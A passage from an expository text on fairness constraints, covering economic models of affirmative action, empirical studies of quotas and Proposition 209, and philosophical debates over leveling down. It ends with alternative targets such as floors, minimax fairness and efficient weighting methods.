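Coate and Loury then require employers to promote the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. In an example based on one in their paper, qualified workers pass the test 70% of the time, unqualified workers fail it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. The better job is worth 0.7 to a worker, and training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the share of a group that trains is 0.7 times how much training raises a worker's chance of promotion. The employer gains 2 by promoting a qualified worker and loses 3 by promoting an unqualified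 one. Group A makes up 5% of workers.

| | Group B | Group A, no quota | Group A, with quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the employer promotes | Pass or unclear | Pass only | Pass, unclear and 21% of fails |
| Chance of promotion if trained | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Chance of promotion if untrained | 20% | 0% | 37% |
| Difference training makes | 80 points | 70 points | 63 points |
| Share of group that trains | 56% | 49% | 44% |
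| Share of group promoted | 65% | 34% | 65% |

Without a quota, the employer promotes workers with unclear results in group B but not in group A. Promoting a worker is worthwhile for the employer only if they are at least 60% likely to be qualified. After an unclear result, that likelihood is 66% in group B but 59% in group A.

When the quota begins, promoting everyone in group A with an unclear result raises the group's rate only to 59%. To close the remaining gap, the employer can turn away some group B workers with unclear results, losing about 0.28 on each, or promote some group A workers who failed, losing 3 on each. Group B is 19 times as large, so the employer would have to turn away 19 workers there, losing more than 5 in total, to narrow the gap as much as one extra promotion in group A does. It therefore promotes group A workers who failed.

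An untrained worker in group A now has a reasonable chance of promotion, so fewer workers in the group train. This raises the number of failing workers employers have to promote, which further weakens the incentive to train, until the share that trains settles at 44%. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. If the government ended the quota, employers would go back to rejecting group A workers with unclear results, and the group's promotion rate would fall to 34%.

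The quota harms group A's skills and its prospects if the quota ends. While the quota lasts, the group's members are better off, with their average payoff after training costs rising from 0.12 to 0.36. The employer's average profit on a worker from group A falls from 0.69 to 0.26.

### When a quota removes the stereotype

If group A made up 20% of workers in the same example, the employer would lose less by turning away a few group B workers with unclear results. Everyone in group A with an unclear result would get the job, so group A would have the same incentive to train that group B had at the start. Within three rounds, about 56% of each group would be trained, and the government could end the quota without changing promotions. Equal lending rates followed a similar pattern, with the worst effects on group A when it was a small minority.

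Coate and Loury also give a general condition under which a parity rule succeeds. Raising the standard for a group excludes some workers who would have met the old one, but it may also lead more people to train. If the first effect is always larger, each promotion rate corresponds to exactly one standard. Equal promotion rates then mean equal standards, so both groups have the same incentive to train and employers have no reason to expect less of group A.

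This generally happens when the test is a poor indicator of who trained, or when training would be a poor investment for the average worker even with the strongest possible incentive. Neither is true in the example, because only untrained workers fail the test, and the average training cost of 0.5 is below the largest possible benefit of 0.56.

Even a quota that removes the stereotype can leave both groups worse off by leveling down skills. Coate and Loury point out that employers may come to think less of group B instead of more of group A.

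A quota can also widen a skill gap that stereotypes did not cause. Suppose training is harder for group A because its schools are worse, and the standard for each group is already below the level that gives the strongest incentive to train. Even a modest push toward parity lowers group A's standard and raises group B's, so fewer people in group A train and more people in group B do.

Like a quota, paying employers to promote people from group A encourages them to lower the standard. Paying the workers who win promotion makes training more attractive at any standard, so Coate and Loury generally prefer it. But if employers promote nobody from group A, a bonus for promotion gives nobody in the group a reason to train, and a quota may be the only way to make progress.

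Laboratory results have been better than the theory's worst case. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the outcome in which the quota removes the stereotype. Under conditions that should have produced the patronizing outcome, participants invested more than the theory predicted. The researchers attribute this to a certainty effect, in which people place extra value on a guaranteed result, such as the promotion that training guarantees under the quota in the example above. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, paid firms subsidies of varying size and duration for hiring from the group they had discriminated against. The subsidies all had nearly the same effect, practically eliminating discrimination while firms received them.

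### A temporary rule for entry-level jobs

In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen (2017) reach a more hopeful conclusion by applying parity only to entry-level jobs. In their model, ability has the same distribution in both groups, but education is harder to obtain for people whose group has a worse reputation, meaning that fewer of its members have recently done well at work. This added difficulty represents differences in access to schools, contacts and other resources.

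Entry-level employers must hire the same share of each group. They can see how much each applicant has invested in education, and they set a lower requirement for group A because its members face higher costs. The people they hire therefore come from the same part of the ability range in both groups. Those workers later compete for permanent jobs. Employers filling those jobs may hire whomever they like, and they choose people with a strong record of results.

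The groups converge because effort partly makes up for a lack of qualifications. Suppose workers who make a high effort succeed 90% of the time. With low effort, qualified workers succeed 60% of the time and unqualified ones 30%. High effort is too demanding for 30% of qualified workers and 60% of unqualified ones. Overall, 81% of qualified workers succeed and 54% of unqualified ones do, a difference of 27 points. If the share of qualified workers is 20 points lower among group A's hires, their success rate is only 0.2 × 27 = 5.4 points lower. The two groups' reputations therefore move closer together, which brings education costs closer for the next generation. Eventually employers would choose equal shares even without the rule.

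This argument also requires that a small improvement in reputation doesn't cause a larger rise in the share of people who qualify. Hu and Chen state this in their proof without deriving it from their other assumptions. If qualification responded very strongly to reputation, the groups could settle at different levels even under the rule.

Hu and Chen also claim that the fair equilibrium Pareto dominates the unequal ones that can arise without the rule, provided employers still want more skilled workers at the highest wage they will pay. Some people in group B lose entry-level jobs, but Hu and Chen count them as no worse off because none would have gone on to a permanent job. This reasoning leaves out whatever the entry-level job was worth to them. Hu and Chen acknowledge that outcomes may not be fair by any definition before the market reaches that equilibrium.

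### One standard for two different groups

Coate and Loury assume that a test result is equally informative about both groups. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019) drop that assumption in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*. In their main model, an institution applies one rule to everyone and updates it each round to maximize its own benefit. People invest in qualifications if the reward for being selected, multiplied by how much investing raises their chance of selection, exceeds their cost of investing.

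Suppose a test understates group A's abilities. Qualified members of group A score above 0.4 and unqualified members score below it, while in group B the dividing line is 0.8. The groups are the same size, scores are spread evenly on either side of each line, and the institution gains as much from a qualified person as it loses on an unqualified one. The reward is 0.6, and investment costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

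| Cutoff for everyone | Group A qualified | Group B qualified | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 60% | Yes |
| 0.57 | 43% | 43% | No |
| 0.4 | 60% | 30% | Yes |

A cutoff of 0.8 identifies group B's qualified members perfectly but rejects most of group A's, so few people in group A invest in becoming qualified. The institution then has little reason to lower the cutoff. The balanced outcome is unstable because a small difference between the groups leads the institution to favor one, which widens the difference.

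Liu, Wilson and colleagues examine separate cutoffs and investment subsidies rather than a parity rule. In their example, cutoffs of 0.4 for group A and 0.8 for group B would lead 60% of each group to qualify, and the institution would make no mistakes. Real scores rarely separate qualified from unqualified people so cleanly. In a simulation with American credit scores, separate rules raised the share of white and Asian people who qualified and lowered it for Black and Hispanic people, though by less than 3 percentage points. In two further versions, which covered only Asian and Hispanic people and assumed different investment costs, separate rules could leave one group far less qualified than a single rule would, depending on how many people were qualified at the start. Subsidizing a group's investment costs generally worked better, although large subsidies for one group sometimes reduced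 investment by other groups.

### What admission tells an employer

A parity rule in college admissions can also affect how employers treat graduates. Kannan, Roth and Ziani (2018), in *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action*, study this in a model where students' abilities are fixed. A college admits students by exam score and then grades them, but exam scores and grades both measure ability imperfectly. An employer then estimates each graduate's ability from their grade, their group and their admission to the college.

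Using the same admission cutoff for both groups doesn't lead employers to treat graduates alike. Suppose ability averages 0 in group A and 1 in group B, with a variance of 1 in each, and a grade equals ability plus random error with a variance of 1. Leaving aside what admission reveals, the best estimate of a student's ability is halfway between the grade and the group average. A grade of 2 gives an estimate of 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B, so the employer will demand a higher grade from group A. If the college lowers group A's cutoff to equalize admission rates, admission becomes weaker evidence of ability for that group, and the employer will demand an even higher grade.

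Kannan and colleagues ask whether a college can give equally able students from different groups the same chance of being hired, or lead employers to ignore group membership. It can do both by withholding grades and using a single admission cutoff high enough that employers want to hire everyone admitted. If grades are informative, the college can do neither across a range of employers with different hiring costs, unless it admits nobody or sometimes penalizes higher exam scores. These results assume that exams are unbiased. If exams understated one group's ability, an employer would have reason to think more highly of the students admitted from that group.

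### Why the models disagree

The effect of parity on skills depends largely on whether people can get the reward without the skill. In Coate and Loury's model, untrained workers sometimes pass the test, and a lower standard lets more of them pass. In Hu and Chen's model, employers can see what applicants have invested, so even a lower requirement rewards only those who meet it. Their parity rule also applies only to entry-level jobs, so workers still need good results to get a permanent job.

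In Hu and Chen's model, one generation's success makes education cheaper for the next, a benefit that Coate and Loury leave out. Kannan and colleagues do not model investment, so an admissions rule can only change what employers infer about students. They note that any effect on investment would be slow, since a new generation has to notice the opportunities and respond to them well before it looks for work.

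An institution considering parity could find out which model is closer to its situation. It would need to know how often unqualified people pass its selection process and whether people prepare more or less when the standard changes.

### Evidence from affirmative action

The field evidence comes from human-run policies, which only partly resemble a system optimizing under a parity constraint. The main American regulation, Executive Order 11246, required larger federal contractors to set goals for employing minorities and make a "good faith" effort to reach them. In a sample from the 1970s, contractors rarely met their goals. The regulator reviewed only about 1% of workplaces in 2004. A system that must hit an exact rate with the least loss to its objective is closer than these contractors to the employer in Coate and Loury's model.

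*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) uses the fact that companies gain and lose federal contracts at different times. It follows 36,030 workplaces from 1978 to 2004 that became subject to the regulation and later left it, and compares them with workplaces that never had a federal contract. Before the first contract, the Black share of employees followed the same trend in both groups. At the regulated workplaces, it then rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points over five years, from about 14%. In the five years after the obligation ended, it rose by another 0.8 points.

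In the patronizing equilibrium, employers return to their old standard once a quota ends. Miller found no sign of this, but the study does not directly test Coate and Loury's mechanism. A single employer's contract hardly changes workers' incentive to train across a whole labor market, and the data include the number of employees but not their skills.

Miller's explanation is that the regulation led employers to get better at judging applicants, perhaps by training personnel staff, developing job tests or building ties with schools. They would have had reason to keep using these methods afterward. Miller presents evidence for this but can't rule out other causes, such as employers revising their beliefs about Black workers. The employer in Coate and Loury's model can't improve its test, and neither can an automated system that can only move its cutoffs.

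Earlier work by Kurtulus found a much smaller effect, less than 0.1 points, which disappeared within about four years. Miller argues that such studies understate the effect because they compare contractors with a group that includes former contractors, whose Black share is still higher because of the regulation.

Stronger obligations also had lasting effects. In *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, Miller and Segal (2012) studied law enforcement agencies that courts had ordered to adopt affirmative action after discrimination lawsuits. Black employment rose by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends, and these gains did not erode in the fifteen years after the programs ended. Court-ordered hiring quotas are closer to a parity constraint than a contractor's goals are, but this study also measured employment rather than skills.

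California made the opposite change in 1998, when Proposition 209 banned race-based affirmative action at its public universities. Bleemer (2021), in *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility After California's Proposition 209*, tracked the later education and wages of everyone who applied to the University of California from 1994 to 2002. The study compared how outcomes changed for applicants from underrepresented minorities with how they changed for other applicants (a difference-in-differences design). After the ban, minority applicants went to lower-quality colleges and earned fewer degrees, both overall and in science and engineering. The decline was largest among those with weaker academic records, the students the ban should have helped most under the mismatch hypothesis.

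The ban also deterred thousands of qualified minority students from applying to the university, according to the published version (2022). The paper concludes that affirmative action had helped minority applicants more than it hurt the white and Asian applicants who narrowly missed a place. The fall in applications shows that people respond to how they expect a college to select them. But applying is a much smaller step than acquiring a skill, and these results don't show whether the ban changed how hard students worked at school.

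*Affirmative action and university fit* reports that minority students' graduation rates rose by 4.35 percentage points after the same ban. The researchers attribute 18% of that rise, or about 0.8 points, to a better match between students and campuses. This finding and the earlier one can both be true, because a ban that excludes students with weaker preparation can raise the graduation rate among those who still enroll, even if fewer minority applicants earn a degree.

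*The Direct and Spillover Effects of Large-scale Affirmative Action* (2023), a later study, compares programs at UERJ, an elite Brazilian university, that affirmative action affected to different degrees. In the more affected programs, the top students, whose places were not at risk, went on to earn less, and the effect was about as large 10 to 13 years after they applied. They were just as likely to graduate, and their entrance exam scores had not changed relative to those in less affected programs. Employers who couldn't tell how a graduate had been admitted may have taken the degree as weaker evidence of ability. Students may also have learned less from their classmates or made fewer useful contacts.

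## Whether a loss that helps no one can be justified

In the worked lending example, group B lost 480 loans under parity, although the lender could have given group A its 120 extra loans without refusing those. The refusals look wasteful unless equality is valuable in itself. Philosophers have debated this for decades, mostly using imaginary cases, and some have now applied the argument to algorithms.

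### The leveling-down objection

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, examines telic egalitarianism (from the Greek *telos*, "goal"), the belief that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Telic egalitarians count inequality as a defect in an outcome even when it causes no envy, conflict or humiliation.

Suppose half of a population can see and half is blind. If the sighted went blind too, the inequality would disappear. Telic egalitarians have to call this an improvement in one respect, although it does nothing for those who were already blind. They have to say the same about a natural disaster that destroys only the extra wealth of the rich. Many people find this absurd, and Parfit named their complaint the leveling-down objection.

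The objection is that egalitarians find something good in blinding people for the sake of equality, even if they don't want to do it. Nearly all egalitarians value other things besides equality, so they can say that the change would be terrible overall. Parfit (2012) later argued that getting the overall verdict right isn't enough, because a theory may still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse.

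### Whether a good must be good for someone

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin traces the objection's force to a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. Temkin thinks the Slogan also explains much of the appeal of Pareto efficiency in economics. It probably also explains why computer scientists treat a Pareto-dominated classifier as an obvious failure.

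In Temkin's first counterexample, a generation can either use up natural resources and have children now, or conserve the resources and have children a few years later. Different children would be born in each case. Those born under the wasteful policy have worse lives, but they would not otherwise have existed, so the policy is worse for nobody. Most people still think it is the worse policy.

A defender could limit the Slogan to choices that don't affect who exists, so Temkin adds a case with a fixed population. In one afterlife, saints fare better than sinners. In another, nobody is worse off than in the first, but the sinners fare better than the saints. Anyone who sees something bad in the second afterlife has to give up the Slogan. Replying that injustice is in itself bad for the saints doesn't help, because an egalitarian could then say that inequality is bad for people in the same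 way.

Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where half are, because undeserved inequality is unfair and unfairness is bad. His argument defends the view that equality has value but doesn't show how much. It also applies only to people who are worse off through no fault or choice of their own, and a group's lower approval rate doesn't establish that its members are in that position.

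### How much equality would have to be worth

Most egalitarians are pluralists, who weigh equality against how well off people are. Parfit compares three outcomes: everyone at a welfare level of 150, half at 199 and half at 200, or half at 101 and half at 200. Most pluralists would rank the outcome with 199 and 200 first, because the inequality is tiny and everyone is much better off than at 150. They would rank 150 for everyone second. In the less clear cases between these, they have no rule for how much equality is worth and must use their judgment.

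A simple formula shows what is at stake for a parity target. Suppose a screening system finds 60% of cancers in group A and 80% in group B, the groups have equal numbers of cancers, and nothing can raise group A's rate. Let each percentage point of recall count as one unit of welfare, and let w be the weight on the gap:

value = average recall − w × gap

| Outcome | Group A | Group B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
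| Current system | 60% | 80% | 70 − 20w |
| Group B lowered to group A's level | 60% | 60% | 60 |
| Both groups lowered | 50% | 50% | 50 |

Lowering group B's recall is an improvement overall only if w is above 0.5. Lowering both groups to 50% is an improvement only if w is above 1, which means giving one point of the gap more weight than one point of recall for everybody.

The weight w can't be large if leveling down is never to count as an overall improvement. If the better-off group has a share s of the cancers, closing the gap by lowering that group's recall one point lowers average recall by s points, so w can be at most s. If the group has 1% of the cancers, w can be at most 0.01. Gustafsson (2020) argues in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* that the objection limits pluralists in a similar way, given one method of measuring how bad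 inequality is.

Christiano and Braynen propose a "common good" conception of equality, under which equality itself is a reason to prefer everyone being better off to everyone being worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues recount Christiano and Braynen's example of a lifeboat that will sink unless one of its three passengers goes overboard. If equality means only the absence of differences, it is better served by letting all three drown. Under the common good conception, equal recall at 80% would serve equality better than equal recall at 60%, even though the parity gap is zero in both cases. But a preference among equal outcomes doesn't by itself settle the harder comparison between 60% for both groups and the current 60% and 80%.

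### Giving priority to the worse off

Parfit's alternative is the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. How much it matters depends on that person's absolute level, not on how they compare with others. In Parfit's analogy, people at high altitude would find it just as hard to breathe if no one were lower down.

Blinding the sighted then has nothing in its favor, because it benefits nobody. In the screening example, the current system is better than both alternatives on every version of the view. The view would still allow a loss in group B that helped group A. If a point of recall counted double in group A, a one-point gain there would justify a loss of up to two points in group B.

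Temkin discusses an argument by Ingmar Persson that the priority view also conflicts with the Slogan. If finding a cancer benefits a patient equally in either group, counting it double in group A adds moral value without further benefiting any patient. So people who reject equality because they think every good must be good for someone have reason to reject priority as well. The priority view still avoids the original objection, since on that view a change that helps no one is not good in any way.

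Accepting the priority view also means giving up any concern with equality itself, as Temkin points out. If a new system raised group B's recall from 80% to 95% and left group A's at 60%, the change would be only an improvement under this view. Someone who thinks the wider gap is even a small reason for regret holds some form of egalitarianism.

### Equality as a duty

Telic egalitarians judge outcomes, whereas what Parfit calls deontic egalitarianism concerns how people treat one another. On the deontic view, inequality is unjust only if someone wrongly produced or maintained it. Parfit illustrates the difference with two populations separated by an ocean that nobody has crossed. One is much better off, and neither knows that the other exists. A telic egalitarian can regret the inequality, but a deontic egalitarian sees no injustice, because nobody has done anything wrong.

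Parity targets fit the deontic reading well. A bank's target covers only how the bank treats its own applicants, not every inequality between the groups. On this reading, someone can defend equal recall by claiming that the hospital owes both groups the same treatment, without claiming that 60% recall for both groups is in any way a better outcome than 60% for one and 80% for the other.

How far this helps depends on what the duty requires. Parfit describes one version in which there is a reason to remove inequality only when doing so benefits the worse off. That version avoids the objection, but it doesn't support meeting the target by lowering group B's recall. Under another version, anyone who gives a good to some must give it to all, so an institution can also meet the duty by giving it to nobody. This version supports the target as written, but its defenders must explain why the hospital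 should meet its duty by missing cancers in group B patients.

The duty might instead be to avoid favoritism. Parfit observes that if people openly tried to distribute something equally and their procedure innocently failed, a concern about favoritism gives no reason to correct the result. A gap that remains after developers have done everything they can for group A would be such a failure.

### Harm as the standard

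In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen argues that there is no moral reason to pursue parity for its own sake. His cases concern a hospital that uses software to tell malignant tumors from benign ones. Missing a malignant tumor is fatal, and treatment has severe side effects.

In one case, tumors are malignant in 50% of majority patients and 20% of minority patients. A perfect system would violate demographic parity, and the hospital could achieve parity only by misdiagnosing people. In another case, the system correctly diagnoses 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients, and the hospital can't raise the lower figure. It could equalize accuracy by misdiagnosing four more majority patients in every hundred, but this would help no minority patient. Thomsen sees nothing good in either change.

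Thomsen doubts that replies like Temkin's can defend parity targets. Egalitarians care about how people's whole lives go, and rates of diagnosis or error often don't reflect that. A parity target can also be met by lowering either a privileged group or a deprived one. In the example where group A had fewer loans but a higher true positive rate, equal opportunity lowered the deprived group, and an egalitarian would object to that as strongly as anyone.

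On Thomsen's own account, indirect discrimination, in which a rule applied to everyone disadvantages one group, is bad when and because it causes harm. If better training could raise accuracy for minority patients without making others worse off, failing to provide that training harms them. If nothing could raise it, the lower accuracy isn't a harm of this kind.

A university with 100 places is the difficult case for this account, because a different ranking changes who is refused but not how many. Thomsen answers that the same refusal does more damage to people who are already vulnerable. Unequal treatment can also harm people by stigmatizing them. If a hospital used software to diagnose majority patients and flipped a coin for minority patients, it would humiliate the minority patients even when the coin gave the right diagnosis.

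The tumor cases are persuasive about medicine, but they don't prove the general conclusion that parity never gives an institution a reason to act. They show only that it sometimes gives none. Similarly, promises are usually binding, even though one made at gunpoint may not be.

Mittelstadt and colleagues start instead from the practice of fair machine learning. Developers who measure fairness only as a gap between groups can correct only that gap. The field therefore enforces what they call "strict egalitarianism by default", the view that equality is all that matters. Few philosophers hold this view, and most developers never chose it.

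Calling the system strictly egalitarian is not quite accurate, because it also pursues profit or accuracy. In the penalized objective, U − λ × gap, U measures the institution's interest, whereas a pluralist would use people's welfare. A bank with this objective therefore weighs equality against its own losses rather than those of the people affected. That is arguably a worse fault than strict egalitarianism, since no moral theory recommends it.

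### What a loss might achieve

Leveling down may still be worthwhile for its indirect effects. Some goods are valuable partly because other people don't have them. If borrowers from both groups bid for the same houses, fewer loans to group B could lower the prices that group A pays. Group A would then gain from group B's loss, even though the bank's approval rates would show leveling down.

Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of American college sports, where prestigious men's teams have received far more money than women's teams. Most colleges couldn't afford to fund every team at that level, so fair funding may require cutting the men's budgets. The argument doesn't extend to cancer screening, because no patient benefits when the system misses someone else's tumor.

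A loss might also be justified because it expresses equal standing. In *Levelling Down*, Wolff (2000) argues that leveling down is sometimes right even if the worst off gain nothing, in special cases where the inequality has symbolic meaning. A courthouse with a grand entrance reserved for one race might be an example. Closing that entrance could be right even if everyone then had to use the shabby one. A difference in error rates is less likely to have such a meaning, particularly if the public doesn't know about it.

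On Thomsen's account, too, developers have a reason to promote equality as long as the reduction in stigma outweighs the harm from lost accuracy. A harm-based standard can therefore permit some leveling down, but only after someone has compared the two harms.

The loss could also put pressure on an institution. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could make a model worse for the advantaged group, so that a company has nothing worth deploying until the model works for everyone. They compare this to what Benton County, Oregon, did when opponents sued to stop it from extending marriage to same-sex couples. The county stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone until the dispute over the state's law was resolved.

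A parity target might do better than a floor at pressuring an institution to improve. In the worked example, parity cost the bank five times as much profit as the floor did, which gave it a much stronger reason to look for more good borrowers in group A. But parity also meant fewer loans for group B, and the pressure would achieve nothing if better data on group A didn't exist. A hospital might face little pressure, since patients bear most of the harm from a missed cancer.

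Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that such justifications rarely fit fair machine learning. The justifications depend on a goal that someone has stated and defended, but developers usually level down without intending to. Reporting only the gap between groups also hides the loss, as the toolkit tests showed, and a loss that nobody has noticed can't put pressure on a company or send a message about equal standing.

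### When equal withdrawal is an insult

In 1962 the city of Jackson, Mississippi, ran four swimming pools for white residents and one for Black residents. After the federal courts ruled against segregation in its public facilities, the city desegregated its parks, golf courses, auditoriums and zoo. But it closed the four pools it owned and gave up its lease on the fifth, which the YMCA owned and kept open for whites only. Black residents sued to have the pools reopened to everyone. The US Supreme Court ruled five to four for the city in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971).

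Justice Black's majority opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, said that the city had no duty to run swimming pools and had closed them to everyone. The majority also held that a law does not violate equal protection solely because of the motives of the people who voted for it. After the closure, an auditor would have measured access to the city's pools as equal, at zero for both groups.

Justice White argued in dissent that the closure expressed an official view that Black people were unfit to share a pool with whites. He also argued that it discouraged protest, because Black residents now knew that if they sued, they could lose even the segregated facilities they had. Justice Blackmun, who voted with the majority, saw no such message in the closure. He pointed out that the pools had lost money and that all the city's other recreational facilities had stayed open. White noted that before desegregation,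 the city had accepted a loss of about $11,700 a year on three of its pools to keep fees low.

Eisenberg (1986) writes in *Palmer v. Thompson 402 U.S. 217 (1971)* that two Supreme Court decisions, in 1976 and 1977, undermined the Court's earlier statement that motive is irrelevant. White's argument about the message of the closure depends heavily on motive, because the insult was that the city preferred no pools to shared ones. A bank that refuses loans to group B because that is the cheapest way to meet a target expresses no such contempt for group A.

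The argument about protest applies to any institution that responds to a complaint about unequal service by making the service worse. People learn that complaining is risky, whatever the institution's motive. The advantaged group may also blame the people who complained. Mittelstadt and colleagues count this backlash and the loss of solidarity between groups among the harms of leveling down.

### When the protected group also loses

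Fewer of the arguments for accepting a loss apply when the group the target is meant to help also loses. Black residents of Jackson lost the pool they had been using. In the tests on celebrity photographs, penalizing the gap in recall between two groups lowered recall for both.

Strict equality still favors this outcome because the gap has narrowed. Temkin could still call it better in one respect, but a pluralist would need to give equality an extreme weight to prefer it overall, such as the w above 1 in the screening example. The outcome satisfies the duty to treat both groups alike, but not the version of that duty that requires a benefit to the worse off. The priority view gives the most weight to losses of the worse off, so its objection to this outcome is stronger than its objection to a loss to group B alone. Thomsen's account also counts against the outcome, unless the worse-off group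 gains more from reduced stigma than it loses from the extra errors.

The indirect arguments can apply, but under narrower conditions. Where people compete, group A might lose some loans and still come out ahead because group B lost many more. A temporary loss might also be worth bearing if it forces an improvement. In Oregon, the suspension applied to same-sex couples too, but gay and lesbian residents understood it as a step toward equal status, according to the legal scholar Deborah Brake, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues quote. In Jackson, by contrast, Black residents went to court to reverse the closure.

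An institution that wants to justify a loss to group A by its benefits to that same group can ask the group's members whether they accept the loss. Training a network with a fairness penalty doesn't include this step, and the people whose cases the network misses may never find out that they bore part of the loss.

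## Targets designed to prevent these harms

Researchers have proposed targets that prevent either leveling down or delayed harm, though few prevent both.

### Floors

A floor replaces the limit on the gap with a minimum rate, m, for every group:

maximize U, subject to r(A) ≥ m and r(B) ≥ m

Lowering group B's rate never helps an institution satisfy this target, which Mittelstadt and colleagues call a minimum rate constraint. They compared it with parity in two experiments on the Adult data, varying each group's cutoff and keeping only the classifiers that no other classifier beat on both accuracy and fairness. In the first, when they measured fairness by the gap in selection rates, men's rate fell steadily as the gap closed. When they measured it by the lower of the two rates, women's rate rose until it matched men's, and then both rose together. The second experiment used true negative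 rates and gave a similar but noisier result. They reported training-data results for both experiments because results on new data would have been noisier still.

For any given gap, a floor usually reduces accuracy more than a parity constraint does, because it rules out narrowing the gap by making the better-off group worse off, which would lose less accuracy. Raising women's selection rate to match men's reduced accuracy more than stopping at the rate women had reached under demographic parity. But an institution can choose a floor well below the level that would equalize the groups.

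In the worked lending example, parity cost the bank 180 of its 500 profit and gave group A 320 loans. For the same 180, the bank could instead set a floor of 47%. Group A would then get 468 loans, and group B would keep all 800 of its loans.

Someone still has to choose the floor's level, m, because a level that is too low changes nothing and one that is too high can cause the same delayed harm as parity. In the lending example, 47% is also about where relative harm to group A begins. A floor on recall in cancer screening has a different drawback, because the hospital would have to flag more healthy people in the group with lower recall. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that the hospital should commit the resources to follow up on them.

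A floor also allows losses. Group B's approval rate could fall from 80% to 47% without breaking the rule, for instance if the bank's budget shrank. The rule only removes the incentive to narrow the gap by cutting group B's rate. Splitting an advertising budget between groups, as in the test of Meta's system, works similarly because it guarantees each group a sum of money.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran their experiments with a toolkit called AutoGluon-Fair. *OxonFair* (2024) presents a more recent fairness toolkit.

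### Helping the worst-off group first

Minimax fairness selects the model whose highest group error is as low as possible, so no one has to choose a floor. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) adds that the model must be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other model has a lower error for one group without a higher error for another. Without that condition, a developer could minimize the worst-off group's error, let the other groups' errors rise to the same level, and still satisfy the rule.

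A minimax model, which makes the highest group error as low as possible, gives every group an error at least as low as any equal-error model of the same type would. Let M be the minimax model's highest group error. An equal-error model has the same error e for every group, so e is its highest group error and can't be below M. No group's error under the minimax model is above M, so none is above e.

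To find the minimax model, the algorithm trains a model to minimize a weighted sum of the groups' errors. It then shifts weight toward any group whose error is at least as high as the lowest worst-group error so far, and trains again. The finished model doesn't need a person's group membership as an input.

Martinez and colleagues tested this by using clinical notes to predict which intensive-care patients would die. They defined eight groups by age, ethnicity and survival, and included survival because an ordinary model did badly on patients who died. Accuracy in the groups of patients who died is the share of deaths the model predicts.

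| Model | Average accuracy, all patients | Average across the eight groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 61.9% | 19.0% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4% | 77.5% | 66.8% |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 78.3% | 72.6% |
| Minimax, then adjusted toward equal accuracy | 72.4% | 72.3% | 72.0% |

The last step is leveling down. It reduced the largest difference between groups from 17 points to 11, but the average across groups fell by 6 points and the worst group gained nothing.

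Average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.2% with the minimax model, but most patients survive, so a model can have high average accuracy while missing most deaths. Compared with equal sampling, minimax raised the worst group's accuracy by 5.8 points and lowered the average by 3.2. The benefit was much smaller on the Adult data. With logistic regression, accuracy rose by 0.5 points for men, the group with lower accuracy, and fell by 0.4 for women. These changes were about as large as the variation between random splits of the data. In the chest X-ray study by Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, methods that targeted the worst-off group did no better than balanced sampling.

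Minimax puts no limit on what the other groups may lose. Suppose 100 people in group A and 900 in group B share one model. A change to the model would reduce group A's error from 30% to 29% and raise group B's from 10% to 25%. Minimax requires the change, even though it prevents only one mistake in group A and causes 135 in group B. Under the priority view, the change would be acceptable only if a mistake in group A mattered at least 135 times as much as one in group B. Minimax also relies on correct labels, as Martinez and colleagues acknowledge. In the health-care case, applying it to errors in predicting cost would not have equalized anything that mattered.

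### Choosing only among efficient models

An institution might want to keep its fairness measure but avoid needless losses. BADR, the method that Tanji and colleagues propose, works at two levels. The lower level trains a model to minimize

w_A × (loss in group A) + w_B × (loss in group B)

where the loss measures prediction error and the weights add up to 1. The upper level adjusts the weights to get the best result on whatever fairness measure the developer has chosen.

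The lower level keeps the model efficient, meaning that no other model has a smaller loss in one group without a larger loss in the other. Any model that did would also have a smaller weighted sum of losses, so training would have produced it instead. Some earlier methods gave separate weights to positive and negative cases within each group, which breaks this guarantee. In tests with seven fairness measures, BADR did better on the chosen measure than other efficient methods, including minimax, without reducing accuracy on new data.

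The guarantee protects people only to the extent that the loss it uses reflects their welfare. In medical diagnosis, a patient generally benefits from a more accurate prediction, so efficiency in prediction error is close to efficiency in welfare. A loan applicant, however, benefits from getting the loan even if the bank considers the approval a mistake. Restricting a model to the lowest possible prediction errors might therefore rule out the extra loans that a floor would give group A.

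Martinez and colleagues show that if group membership can be determined from the data, a flexible enough model can give every group its lowest possible error at once. The set of efficient models then shrinks toward a single outcome. If a gap in error between groups remains, only better data can close it without making someone worse off.

### The price of protecting the other group

A developer can also combine a fairness target with a guarantee for the group that would otherwise lose. In *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026) estimate the trade-off involved in doing this when choosing where to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from smoke, at 459 American coal-fired power plants. Their data covered about 2.2 million Medicare beneficiaries in 2005. They compared the poorest quarter of ZIP codes, measured by the share of beneficiaries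 who also qualified for Medicaid, with the rest.

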